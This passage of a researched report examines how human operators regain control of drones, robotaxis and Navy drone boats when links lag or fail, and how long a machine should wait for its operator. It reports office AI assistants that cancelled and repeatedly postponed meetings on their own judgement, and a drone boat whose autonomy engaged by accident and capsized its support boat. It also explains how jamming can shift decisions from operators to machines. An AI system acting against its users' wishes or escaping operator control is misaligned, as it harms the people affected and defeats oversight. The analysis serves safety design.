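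The formula also treats the two delays as independent. A late or jerky picture probably makes the situation harder to understand, so a worse link may lengthen the takeover as well. If the link fails again after the request, *L* has no fixed value, and the machine needs a rule for how long to wait.

Barua extends the formula to links whose delay varies, and calculates the chance that a jump in delay will use up the safety margin. For a drone flying at 25 metres a second over a disaster area, linked through low satellites, the paper gives a margin of about 70 milliseconds and a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding it. However, the drone takes 800 milliseconds to cover its safe distance of 20 metres, and subtracting the paper's own allowances of 250 milliseconds for the person and 80 for the link leaves a margin of about 470 milliseconds. Calculating this probability is useful, but the 2.3 per cent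 figure is not reliable.

### Giving the operator an immediate response

A predictive display is meant to remove the delay the operator perceives. As soon as the operator moves a control, the operator's computer uses a model of the vehicle to draw where the vehicle should go, without waiting for the real picture. The prediction can be only as accurate as the model, and the display will not show a gust of wind or a person stepping into the road until the delayed picture arrives.

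An experiment with simulated touch supports the same principle. In *Sensory Manipulation as a Countermeasure to Robot Teleoperation Delays (2023)*, 41 college students moved objects with a remotely controlled robot while the picture lagged behind. In one condition, they felt simulated contact in time with their own movements. Their performance improved to a level that did not differ significantly from performance without delay (*p* = 0.168), though a larger study might have found a difference.

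Simulated touch is most useful to someone handling an object whose position and shape the computer already knows. It would be less useful to a pilot looking for a vehicle on a road. Neither simulated touch nor a predicted picture can help for long after the downlink fails, because the computer no longer receives the data it needs to correct its model.

Another remedy is to slow the operator down. *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation (2019)* tested remote surgical instruments with a round-trip delay of 750 milliseconds. When the instrument moved one-tenth as far as the operator's hand, people made significantly fewer errors but took longer. Adjusting the scaling based on the instrument's position recovered some of the lost time.

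With less scaling, when the instrument moved three-tenths as far as the hand, operators dropped so many of the rings they were moving that the mistakes slowed them down. For a drone, the equivalent of scaling would be a lower speed or gentler turns whenever the delay increases. In the worked example, halving the speed would halve the 195 metres. However, an attack drone under fire or an aircraft near its stalling speed may not be able to slow down.

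### Telling the operator what the machine is doing

The pilots in the MIT simulator already had the information they needed, so clearer announcements may not be enough to prevent mode confusion. The autopilot's mode appeared at the top of one display and on the control panel, and the head-up display directly in front of them showed the vertical speed as -3200. Airbus later changed the real panel to show four digits for vertical speed, which removes the ambiguity of "-32" but helps only pilots who look at the panel.

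New displays help most when they show information that operators don't already have. In a simulator, airline pilots using a prototype display did significantly better in some scenarios built around known mode problems, but no better in scenarios where another display already showed the relevant information explicitly. An operator regaining a link may therefore gain little from a second label naming the current mode, but could gain much more from a display showing what the vehicle would do when control returned.

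Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested what information a drone's request for human help should include. They recruited 400 people online, without requiring experience of flying drones, and divided them between five versions of the request. Each person watched ten simulated flights in which a drone got into difficulty, for example from strong wind at high altitude. The request lasted ten seconds, and the person then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as descending or landing immediately.

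| Request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% |
| Beep and highlighted icons for the relevant readings | 51.3% |
| Beep, highlighted icons and a spoken explanation | 57.3% |

The other two versions changed how the drone presented the explanation. Shortening the spoken sentence to a few words, such as "Strong wind! High altitude!", did not make people more accurate or faster. Highlighting each icon only when the voice mentioned it did not improve accuracy either, and it slowed people down.

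Speech raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points over beeps alone, but people still chose wrongly more than four times in ten. Participants gave running out of time as the reason in only about 3 per cent of trials, so it does not explain these errors. In five of the 20 scenarios, the drone had a damaged camera or propeller and an obstacle in its path, and could not land where it was. Many people noticed the damage and chose to land immediately, overlooking an icon that showed they couldn't. The system had not highlighted that icon because it was not part of the reason for the request.

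Gundappa and colleagues wanted to measure whether people noticed the problem, so they excluded those scenarios, and two others with unclear landing options, from their later analyses. That suits their question but leaves out much of the difficulty of a real takeover, in which an operator needs to know both what has gone wrong and which responses are still possible. At Grand Forks, the missing information was which command would still stop the landing.

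### Asking earlier, and training

Among the driving studies, earlier takeover requests have the best support, up to a point. Gundappa and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers braked sooner and their heart rates rose less when they heard an alert 20 seconds before the request. In another study, drivers preferred an explanation 30 seconds before the critical point and the request 15 seconds before it.

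The timing of an explanation matters because people need attention to take it in. When a car gave the reason for a takeover request at the same moment as the request, drivers were significantly slower to take the wheel. A remote operator might do better with an early notice that the link is deteriorating and a short request to act later than with one long message at the last moment.

A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues found that results improve as the warning grows longer than the takeover time, but get worse when it is much too long. Drivers may treat it as a false alarm and go back to what they were doing. No single length suits everyone, and in one study elderly drivers preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one. Liang and colleagues propose that the system predict each driver's takeover time and add a margin. The system would need reliable information about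 the driver, such as where they are looking, and a prediction of when the automation will reach its limit.

The evidence on training is weaker because these experiments mostly compared people who already had different amounts of experience. In the Boeing 737 experiment, experienced pilots clearly did better on only three of the tasks. Two of the 14 experienced pilots also forgot to switch on a mode after entering its settings, compared with five of the six who were still in training. In the A320 experiment, experience made no measurable difference. In another set of simulated flights, performance was related to how pilots thought the automation worked, but not to their flight experience or the source of their training.

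Ordinary flying probably teaches pilots the modes they use often and leaves gaps in their knowledge of the others. Sarter and Woods recommended that pilots practise transitions between modes in unusual situations, both during and after the initial course. Their advice fits their results and the accidents at Kanoya and Grand Forks. But to show that such training works, researchers would have to assign similar pilots to different kinds of training and then test them in a situation that none of them had practised.

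Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on handover between levels of automation, looking for evidence on all these remedies. They kept 52 of 188 publications, from fields including uncrewed aircraft, crewed flight, healthcare, shipping, robotics and air traffic control. They found proposals for better interfaces, training, automation and organisation, but concluded that the literature was small and that researchers still needed to establish how well the remedies work for uncrewed aircraft.

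### From simulators and cars to jammed links

The findings on mode confusion are probably the easiest to apply to military operators, because the participants were professional pilots supervising complex automation, and the crews at Kanoya and Grand Forks made similar mistakes in real aircraft. The exact proportions do not apply to remote crews, because their displays depend on a radio link and an airliner's instruments do not.

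Takeover times for drivers are a much poorer guide to how long remote operators need. A car's takeover request reaches the driver through the car's own wiring, even when every radio link is down, but jamming may block a drone's request. The remote operator also has only a screen to work from, and it may have been frozen for minutes. This suggests that remote operators will often need longer to take over.

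Military crews also have some advantages over ordinary drivers. They have more training, they may work in pairs, and an aircraft at high altitude may have minutes to spare where a car has seconds. People are also not always slower in real conditions than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, which is less than half the average in the wider literature. The drivers and situations were probably different, so this doesn't prove that simulators exaggerate takeover times, but a designer cannot add a fixed correction to a simulator result.

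The delay experiments used slow but dependable links. A result for a steady half-second delay is weak evidence about a jammed link, which may fail and return repeatedly. Experimenters also usually follow a schedule meant to be fair, whereas an adversary can choose when to jam, for instance just as the operator begins a correction.

*Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics (2025)* reports early results from a field study in New York State, which came closer to real conditions. Certified pilots flew regular test flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges, including in rural areas with frequent connectivity problems. With more autonomy, the aircraft kept closer to their planned waypoints, but the study found few differences in how well the pilots followed the route or understood the situation. It could easily have missed an effect, because there were few flights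 with high autonomy and the pilots were similar to one another. The study compared levels of autonomy and did not test how pilots resumed control after losing the link.

An experiment on that question would have operators supervise a vehicle for an hour or more, then cut the link without warning and restore it while the vehicle was in a different mode. It would measure how soon the operators first touched the controls, and how long they took to identify the mode and bring the vehicle onto a steady path. Some trials would restore the uplink first, so that the operators' commands took effect before the picture came back.

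## Calculating how long a machine should wait for its operator

A machine that has asked its operator for a decision and received no answer can keep waiting or decide for itself. It cannot tell whether the operator is about to answer or the link is dead. Waiting too long uses up time the machine may not have, but giving up too soon means making a decision that a person would have made better. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) compares these risks by calculating the expected value of different plans. The method was developed for office software, but it applies to any machine whose operator may not answer.

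### Office assistants that waited too long

The software, Electric Elves, ran at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. It gave each member of a research group an assistant program called Friday, which tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. The hardest judgment it made regularly was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user's own answer was usually better than the program's estimate but often slow to arrive. Replies took five minutes on average when the question went to the user's workstation, and an hour when it went to a handheld computer.

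The first version learned from examples when to ask and when to act. Once it had learned to ask about a kind of decision, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the program decided for itself. This helped but caused new failures. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it had learned a rule that did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

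A five-minute limit works well when the program's decision is nearly as good as the user's, but badly when it is much worse. The assistants faced both kinds of decision.

### Planning a sequence of steps

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as somebody makes the decision. The program can ask the user, decide for itself, or change the arrangements to gain time, for example by postponing the meeting for 15 minutes. One strategy is to ask, wait up to five minutes and then decide. A longer one is to ask, postpone the meeting, ask again and then decide.

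The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely a reply is at each moment, what a delay costs everyone involved, and what it costs to buy time. If the program asks the user and takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) × [*H*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) × [*A*(*T*) − *W*(*T*)].

*P*(*t*) is the likelihood of a reply at time *t*, *H* and *A* are the expected quality of the human's and the program's decisions, *W* is the loss caused by waiting, and *S*(*T*) is the chance that no reply has come by *T*. The first part covers replies that arrive in time, and the second the program deciding for itself.

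No strategy is best in every situation. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and a reply is equally likely at every moment, a program that was right to ask the user should keep waiting indefinitely, because waiting never becomes a worse choice than it was at the start. The program should take the decision back if the harm starts to grow faster or a reply becomes less likely. Arranging extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, since it makes little difference if the user would reply promptly or not at all.

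Scerri and colleagues calculated values for the office system from rough estimates of reply times and costs.

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

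The enormous losses come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The last row is more informative because it shows that when a reply is unlikely and many people are waiting, asking first is no better than deciding at once.

### Seven months of use

The final version chose its strategies with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. Ten people used it heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays without asking the user. The program could not postpone a meeting more than three times.

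Scerri and colleagues reported that no assistant repeated the serious early mistakes, and that most of the remaining errors involved asking a few minutes too soon. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the strategies, because the users included the developers and no group kept using the old version for comparison. Some users also adapted by arriving early, in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

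The researchers also varied the assumed reply time in the program. As the reply time increased, the program queried the operator less often, and beyond a certain point it made every decision itself.

Scerri and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, in which operators neglected remotely operated robots to varying degrees. Robots with more autonomy lost less performance as neglect increased. The model predicted curves of the same general shape, but only after they had chosen suitable values for the quality of each party's decisions.

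### A worked example with a link that may be dead

This example is the author's own, not from Scerri and colleagues' work, and its numbers are invented. A drone asks its operator for a decision. The operator's decision would be better than the drone's by *D* = 0.5, on a scale where a perfect decision is worth 1. Each second of waiting lowers the decision's value by *c* = 0.02, so a 25-second wait would cancel the operator's advantage. If the link works, replies arrive at a rate of *m* = 0.2 per second, or after five seconds on average. The link is dead with probability *p*, in which case no reply will come. The drone waits up to *T* seconds for a reply, then decides for itself.

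Let the value of deciding at once be zero. If the link works, the chance of a reply within *T* seconds is 1 − exp(−*mT*), and the drone waits for an average of [1 − exp(−*mT*)]/*m* seconds. If the link is dead, it waits the full *T* seconds for nothing. The expected value of waiting is therefore

*V*(*T*) = (1 − *p*)(*D* − *c*/*m*)[1 − exp(−*mT*)] − *pcT*.

The best *T* is the point at which waiting slightly longer would gain nothing, so the slope of *V* is zero:

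(1 − *p*)(*mD* − *c*) exp(−*mT*) = *cp*.

The left side is the gain from a slightly longer limit when the link works. It shrinks as *T* grows, because an operator with a working link has probably answered by then. The right side is the cost when the link is dead, which stays the same. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = (1/*m*) ln[(1 − *p*)(*mD* − *c*)/(*cp*)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, or if *mD* is no greater than *c*, the drone should decide at once. At *p* = 0.3, *T* is 5 × ln(0.056/0.006), or about 11 seconds. At *p* = 0.7 it is 5 × ln(0.024/0.014), or 2.7 seconds.

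| Chance that the link is dead | Longest wait | Chance that an operator with a working link answers in time | Share of all decisions that the drone makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.9 s | 97% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 11.2 s | 89% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 6.9 s | 75% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 2.7 s | 42% | 87.5% |
| 80% or more | 0 s | 0% | 100% |

More jamming leaves more decisions to the drone. At 70 per cent jamming, the drone makes 70 per cent of the decisions because the link is dead, and another 17.5 per cent because it stops waiting for operators who would have answered.

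The longer the silence lasts, the more likely the link is dead. With these numbers, the drone should stop waiting once that probability reaches 80 per cent, whatever it was at the start. If the link can never fail, the probability stays at zero and the drone should wait indefinitely, which agrees with Scerri and colleagues' result for steady costs.

The example treats a reply as equally likely in every second, including the first. Real operators need time to read the request and look at the picture, and drivers in experiments took about 2.7 seconds on average just to begin responding. A drone that waits only that long is unlikely to get an answer, so it should either wait long enough for a person to reply or decide at once. The example also assumes that each second of waiting does the same harm. That is unrealistic for a drone flying towards a hill, which has to turn before it gets there,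 whatever waiting time the formula gives.

### When an enemy controls the link

The example assumes that *p* is known and does not depend on what the drone does. An enemy with a jammer can make both assumptions false. A drone set for a 30 per cent chance of a dead link waits up to 11.2 seconds. If the enemy raises the chance to 70 per cent, that wait is worth −0.05, so the drone would do better not to ask the operator at all. Records of earlier flights may not help in estimating *p*, because the enemy can leave the link alone on routine missions and jam it when the drone is near something important.

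An enemy who knows the time limit could also leave every decision to the drone by jamming the link for just over 11 seconds after each request. This would help an enemy whose decoys fool the software but would not fool a person. The drone would then be making the most decisions when its judgement was worst. In the formula, worse judgement means a larger *D* and a longer wait, but the drone can lengthen its wait only if it can detect that something is fooling it.

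Planning for the worst case does not solve the problem. If planners assume that the enemy will always jam the link, *p* is 1 and the best wait is zero, so the drone never consults its operator, even when the link is perfect.

A rule that does not depend on *p* gives better protection. Scerri and colleagues let users forbid particular actions, and some users did. A user could stop the assistant from deciding alone in the last five minutes before a meeting, for example. The software applied these bans before looking for the plan with the highest expected value. If a weapon had a similar ban on attacking without an operator's approval, jamming could delay or prevent an attack but not transfer the decision to the machine.

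### Irreversible errors and the choice of a default

Nobody can undo a mistaken attack, but giving *D* a very large value to reflect this lengthens the wait surprisingly little, because the wait grows only with the logarithm of *D*. With *D* a hundred times larger and a 70 per cent chance of a dead link, the drone waits 27 seconds instead of 2.7. When the time runs out, it must still make the decision itself.

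The drone therefore needs a default action for when the operator does not answer, which can be to do nothing. Suppose that a correct attack is worth 1, a mistaken one −20, and doing nothing 0. If the drone identifies its target correctly nine times out of ten, attacking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it should do nothing. Attacking becomes the better default only if the drone is right more than about 95 per cent of the time. This threshold depends on the value of −20, which is a moral and legal judgement and cannot be measured in flight tests.

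If the machine does nothing by default, *D* is how much better the operator's decision is than doing nothing. The loss from waiting may also be much smaller. A drone that can circle safely over a stationary target loses little each second, so it can wait until its fuel runs low. Designers of some attack drones have chosen the opposite default, and these weapons continue to the target after jamming.

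Doing nothing is a bad default when harm is imminent. If a missile is approaching a ship, the crew may die while the machine waits for an operator on a dead link. For later work, Scerri and colleagues suggested letting the machine decide but allowing the user to reverse the decision. That suits a change of route, and it could suit a defensive system that turns towards a threat before it has permission to fire, but it cannot apply to the firing itself, which is irreversible.

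### Many machines asking at once

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that these cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when hundreds of cars do this and rely on the same few helpers.

The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came in that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the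 size of its fleet.

Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars had no notable problems in the first hours. At about 17:00 the number of requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, and at about 17:55 the company suspended its service. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the number of long waits at dark traffic lights is unknown.

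According to the filing, a car that asks for confirmation waits until a remote worker answers. The first office assistants also asked and then waited without a limit. This is easy to defend for a single car, since driving into a junction by mistake could kill someone and a reply normally comes quickly, but much of the harm from waiting falls on people outside the car. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way, and a public transport vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

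Scerri and colleagues pointed out that a person given many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them, but their model dealt with one decision at a time. A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. Suppose that ten workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer that normally takes 30 seconds.

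In the drone example, sharing an operator lowers *m*. If four drones ask at once, each can expect replies at about a quarter of the normal rate. With a 30 per cent chance of a dead link, the best wait for each falls from 11 seconds to zero. All four would decide for themselves and leave the operator with nothing to do, although it would be better for one to ask. A drone that calculates alone cannot find that solution, so something has to compare the requests and choose the one for which a human decision matters most.

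In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays during the power cut worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so the order of the replies may have mattered, because a car at the front of a jam has to move before the others can. Smith had argued for years for a stricter standard on what counts as a safe stopped state. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably less automated than its makers claim. Where there is room, pulling over to the kerb before asking for help would be a better default, because a long wait there disrupts other road users much less.

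KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city supervisors' hearing, gives a figure of 70 remote workers for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) recorded that Waymo declined to disclose the ratio at the hearing, so the number on duty that evening is uncertain. A ratio like this can be enough on a normal day, when cars run into problems at different times. In a power cut, they all have the same problem at once, as would a group of drones within range of a jammer.

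Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context. It also added an alert for sudden surges in requests and, according to the SFCTA, a way to rank operational problems by priority. As in the formula, slower replies led to the machine making more decisions. This is reasonable if the cars can cross dark junctions safely, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can. However, the remedy is specific to dark traffic lights. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that the company suspended its service again in November 2026, when several cars could not get through flooded streets.

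### Recent work on asking for help

Robotics researchers still use transfer-of-control strategies, and some now have the machine learn when to ask. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) used records of earlier missions to train such a rule for exploration robots. The rule weighs how much progress robots made after a person stepped in against how well the robot can manage alone. In simulated and physical tests with users, robots using the rule explored more effectively, made more progress per request and gave their operators less work than robots that asked whenever a measure crossed a fixed threshold. In the drone example, the rule would estimate *D* separately for each decision. That should shorten queues, but neither signal measures whether a request will get through.

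*MOSAIC* (2026) coordinates teams of different robots, which act alone whenever possible but pause their mission to wait for an operator when, for example, a scientist has to choose exactly where to take a measurement. Waiting makes sense there because a measurement in the wrong place may be useless and a stationary robot on a survey is unlikely to block anyone.

*FlyKites* (2025) deals most directly with poor links. Its robots explore an area where communication is limited, and when one needs help, others can form a chain that relays its signals to the operator. This lets the team lower *p*, but it takes robots away from exploring. The operator sets how long the help must last, and the chain has to hold for that whole period. If jamming breaks the chain partway through, the period must restart.

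## US Navy drone boat tests in 2025

Many machines can overload a shared operator if they need help at the same time. They can also overload a shared network by transmitting at the same time, as happened in April 2025 when the US Navy was testing small uncrewed boats in California. Over the next four months, Navy operators also lost control of boats because of a faulty software set-up, a mistaken command, an unexplained stall and a satellite outage.

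The boats look like speedboats without seats. The Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a five-metre boat from BlackSea Technologies in Maryland, appears most often in the reports. Saronic, a rival company in Texas, makes the Corsair. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, which is harder than operating mostly remote-controlled sea drones, as Ukraine had done. Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme that began in 2023, aimed to deliver thousands of aerial and maritime drones by that same month.

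The Navy has said little publicly about the failures. Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reconstructed most of them from internal Navy documents, videos and anonymous sources.

| Month in 2025 | What happened | Reported cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Connections to boats and flying drones faltered | Too much data for the network | A Navy safety report seen by Reuters |
| May | More than a dozen boats stopped and needed towing | Autonomy software rejected commands | A Navy follow-up report seen by the Wall Street Journal |
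| June | A boat under tow sped up and capsized its support boat | A mistaken command, and software that switched on too early | A Navy statement, a book and unnamed sources |
| July | A moving boat hit a stalled one | A software fault in the stalled boat; the rest is unclear | Video and unnamed sources |
| August | About two dozen boats lost contact for almost an hour | A global Starlink outage | Navy documents seen by Reuters, and one unnamed person |

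### One network for every boat

The April tests involved boats and flying drones together and relied on Starlink, SpaceX's network of nearly 10,000 satellites in low orbit. According to the Navy safety report described in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026), Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several vehicles at once used so much data. The report also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

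A small trial can easily miss this problem. Suppose a network can carry 20 megabits a second from a test area and each boat sends 4 megabits a second of video. Five boats would use all of that capacity. With ten boats, the network can carry only half of what they send, and if it divides the capacity equally, all ten operators get a poor picture.

In August, a global Starlink outage cut off millions of users and left about two dozen Navy boats floating off the California coast, halting the test for almost an hour. Intermittent connection problems had disrupted another series of tests in the preceding weeks, and their cause was not immediately clear.

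Navy officials realised in August that Starlink was a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. Sharing a network makes all the boats lose contact together, though it does not make any one boat lose contact more often. Suppose each of 24 boats has a connection that is down 1 per cent of the time. If the connections fail independently, two or more boats are out of contact at once about 2.4 per cent of the time, and all 24 almost never are. If they share one network and only the network can fail, all 24 are out of contact 1 per cent of the time.

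A backup link helps only if it fails separately from the main one. If two independent links are each down 1 per cent of the time, both are down at once 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if one in ten of each link's failures comes from a shared cause, such as a power supply, both are down about 0.11 per cent of the time.

### Outages, jamming and a supplier's decision

The Starlink outage was worldwide, so the boats could not have escaped it by moving, and it ended without any action by the Navy. Jamming usually covers a limited area, which a boat may be able to leave, but an enemy can continue jamming for as long as the boats are nearby. A second, independent satellite network would probably have kept the August test going, but it might do little against a jammer close to the boats that covers both networks' frequencies.

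Jeans notes that the number of Starlink satellites makes the network resilient against attack. An enemy who destroyed a few would leave thousands working. That redundancy did not help in August, because the fault affected the whole network.

The supplier can also cut off the link deliberately. Jeans cites an earlier Reuters report that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops trying to retake territory. SpaceX also provides Starshield, a network for national security users, but using it as a backup would offer little protection if SpaceX decided to cut off service.

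The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to Jeans's requests for comment. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its broad network. Any other links these boats had did not keep the test running, though her description may be true of the Pentagon as a whole.

Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, defended the choice of Starlink because he thought its low cost and near-global availability outweighed the risk of an outage during a military operation. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, said that without Starlink the US government would have no global low-orbit network to use. Clark's argument is persuasive for a boat that can do something useful without a link, but much weaker for one that can only wait for the link to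 return.

### Boats that rejected their commands

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. According to a Wall Street Journal article of 27 November 2025, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same article, puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. The idled boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

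Neither account mentions a lost link. The operators seem to have had a connection but no control, much like the pilot with the frozen workstation at Grand Forks, so a second satellite network would not have helped them. Four sailors wrote in the Navy's follow-up report that unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". They also accused Anduril of misguiding the military. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

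Anduril replied in a blog post that it does "fail … a lot", but said the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and the reporters had left out the context. Failures in testing are reasonable to expect, but the share of tests that fail is a poor guide to how many boats fail each time. If the configuration was at fault, as the sailors' warning implies, one mistake disabled more than a dozen boats, so shared software can be a single point of failure just as a shared network can.

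### The boat under tow

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a GARC out of Channel Islands Harbor when the GARC's engine started. The GARC accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command said in a statement that the GARC had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

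Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The GARC used autonomy software from the defence company L3Harris. The boat's engine was in neutral, and the software was supposed to stay off until the boat was well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock on the autonomy mode, and the mode somehow came on.

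In this mode, the GARC had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the support boat. It sped up and slowed down, crossed from side to side in front of the support boat and capsized it. It then turned back towards the captain in the water, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his boat between the GARC and the man, and a third boat picked him up. The whole episode took three minutes, and he was not seriously hurt.

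Control had passed from a person to a machine by mistake. The captain of the support boat was closest to the danger but could not take control. The operator on the dock, who was not at risk, could change the drone boat's mode.

Reuters reported that this accident and the July collision both resulted from software failures and human error. Its source, an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, said the failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

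This kind of breakdown is possible because several companies' products share control of one boat. BlackSea built the GARC, while L3Harris and Anduril supplied competing software to run it. In a typical arrangement, the boat's own systems operate the engine and steering, and the autonomy software tells them where to go and how fast. Both need the same information about who is in charge. If a message between them is lost, or the two companies' engineers interpreted it differently, the autonomy software may start sending commands while the operator believes the software is locked out. The source did not say which messages failed, so this is only one possible explanation.

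Manson's account and the Reuters report are fairly consistent. The dock operator's mistake explains why the lock was off, and a software failure could explain why the autonomy mode then came on. A separate check could have guarded against both, such as one that blocked autonomy mode inside the harbour whatever messages the boat received.

The Navy held a safety stand-down, a pause in work to review safety, and said it was adding procedures. According to Manson, the boats gained a physical button to block accidental commands like the dock operator's and a prominent display of their current mode, and rival companies began to share safety lessons. The display could warn people nearby, but neither change would necessarily let the captain of a support boat stop a GARC that was already moving.

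L3Harris said the operator who made the mistake did not work for the company, and that its software had proved able to control a mix of vehicles from different manufacturers. Two people told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that bought technology for the tests, had paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The pause came after the July collision, but nobody has said publicly that L3Harris software caused it.

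### The collision in July

A few weeks later, one boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side at speed, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and verified them with two sources. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat by its appearance as a Corsair and the other as a GARC, which seemed to continue on its course.

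The boats collided because the Corsair stopped and the GARC did not avoid it. The software fault that officials were working on may explain why the Corsair stopped, but the public accounts do not explain why the GARC hit it. A GARC can run on its own or by remote control, and it is unclear which mode it was in. If software was steering, it either failed to detect the stationary boat or failed to turn away. If a person was steering, a delayed or narrow camera view could have hidden the Corsair.

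The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause, but said that its tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry".

### When stopping is the wrong default

Stopping is one of the simplest lost-link behaviours. The software cuts the engine and waits for a command, without needing a map, a route or any judgement about other traffic. This is sensible on an empty test range with support boats nearby, because it limits how far a faulty boat can travel and someone can tow it in. The public accounts do not say whether the boats in August were programmed to stop when they lost the link or were already waiting for orders, but the hour seems to have passed without an accident.

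A stopped boat also drifts, moving one nautical mile an hour in a one-knot current, and cannot avoid other boats. The July collision shows the danger, although the Corsair had stalled and was not reported to have lost its link. Stopping is riskier when many boats do it at once, because there may not be enough support boats to collect them quickly; in May, recovering the boats took all night.

In wartime, a stationary boat is an easy target, and an enemy may be able to tow it away and study it. Iran said in September 2026 that it had captured a US underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre vehicle made by Anduril (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). The Pentagon said that an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, and that it was an older model carrying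 no sensitive data or classified sonar. The Pentagon did not address the claim of capture, which Reuters could not verify.

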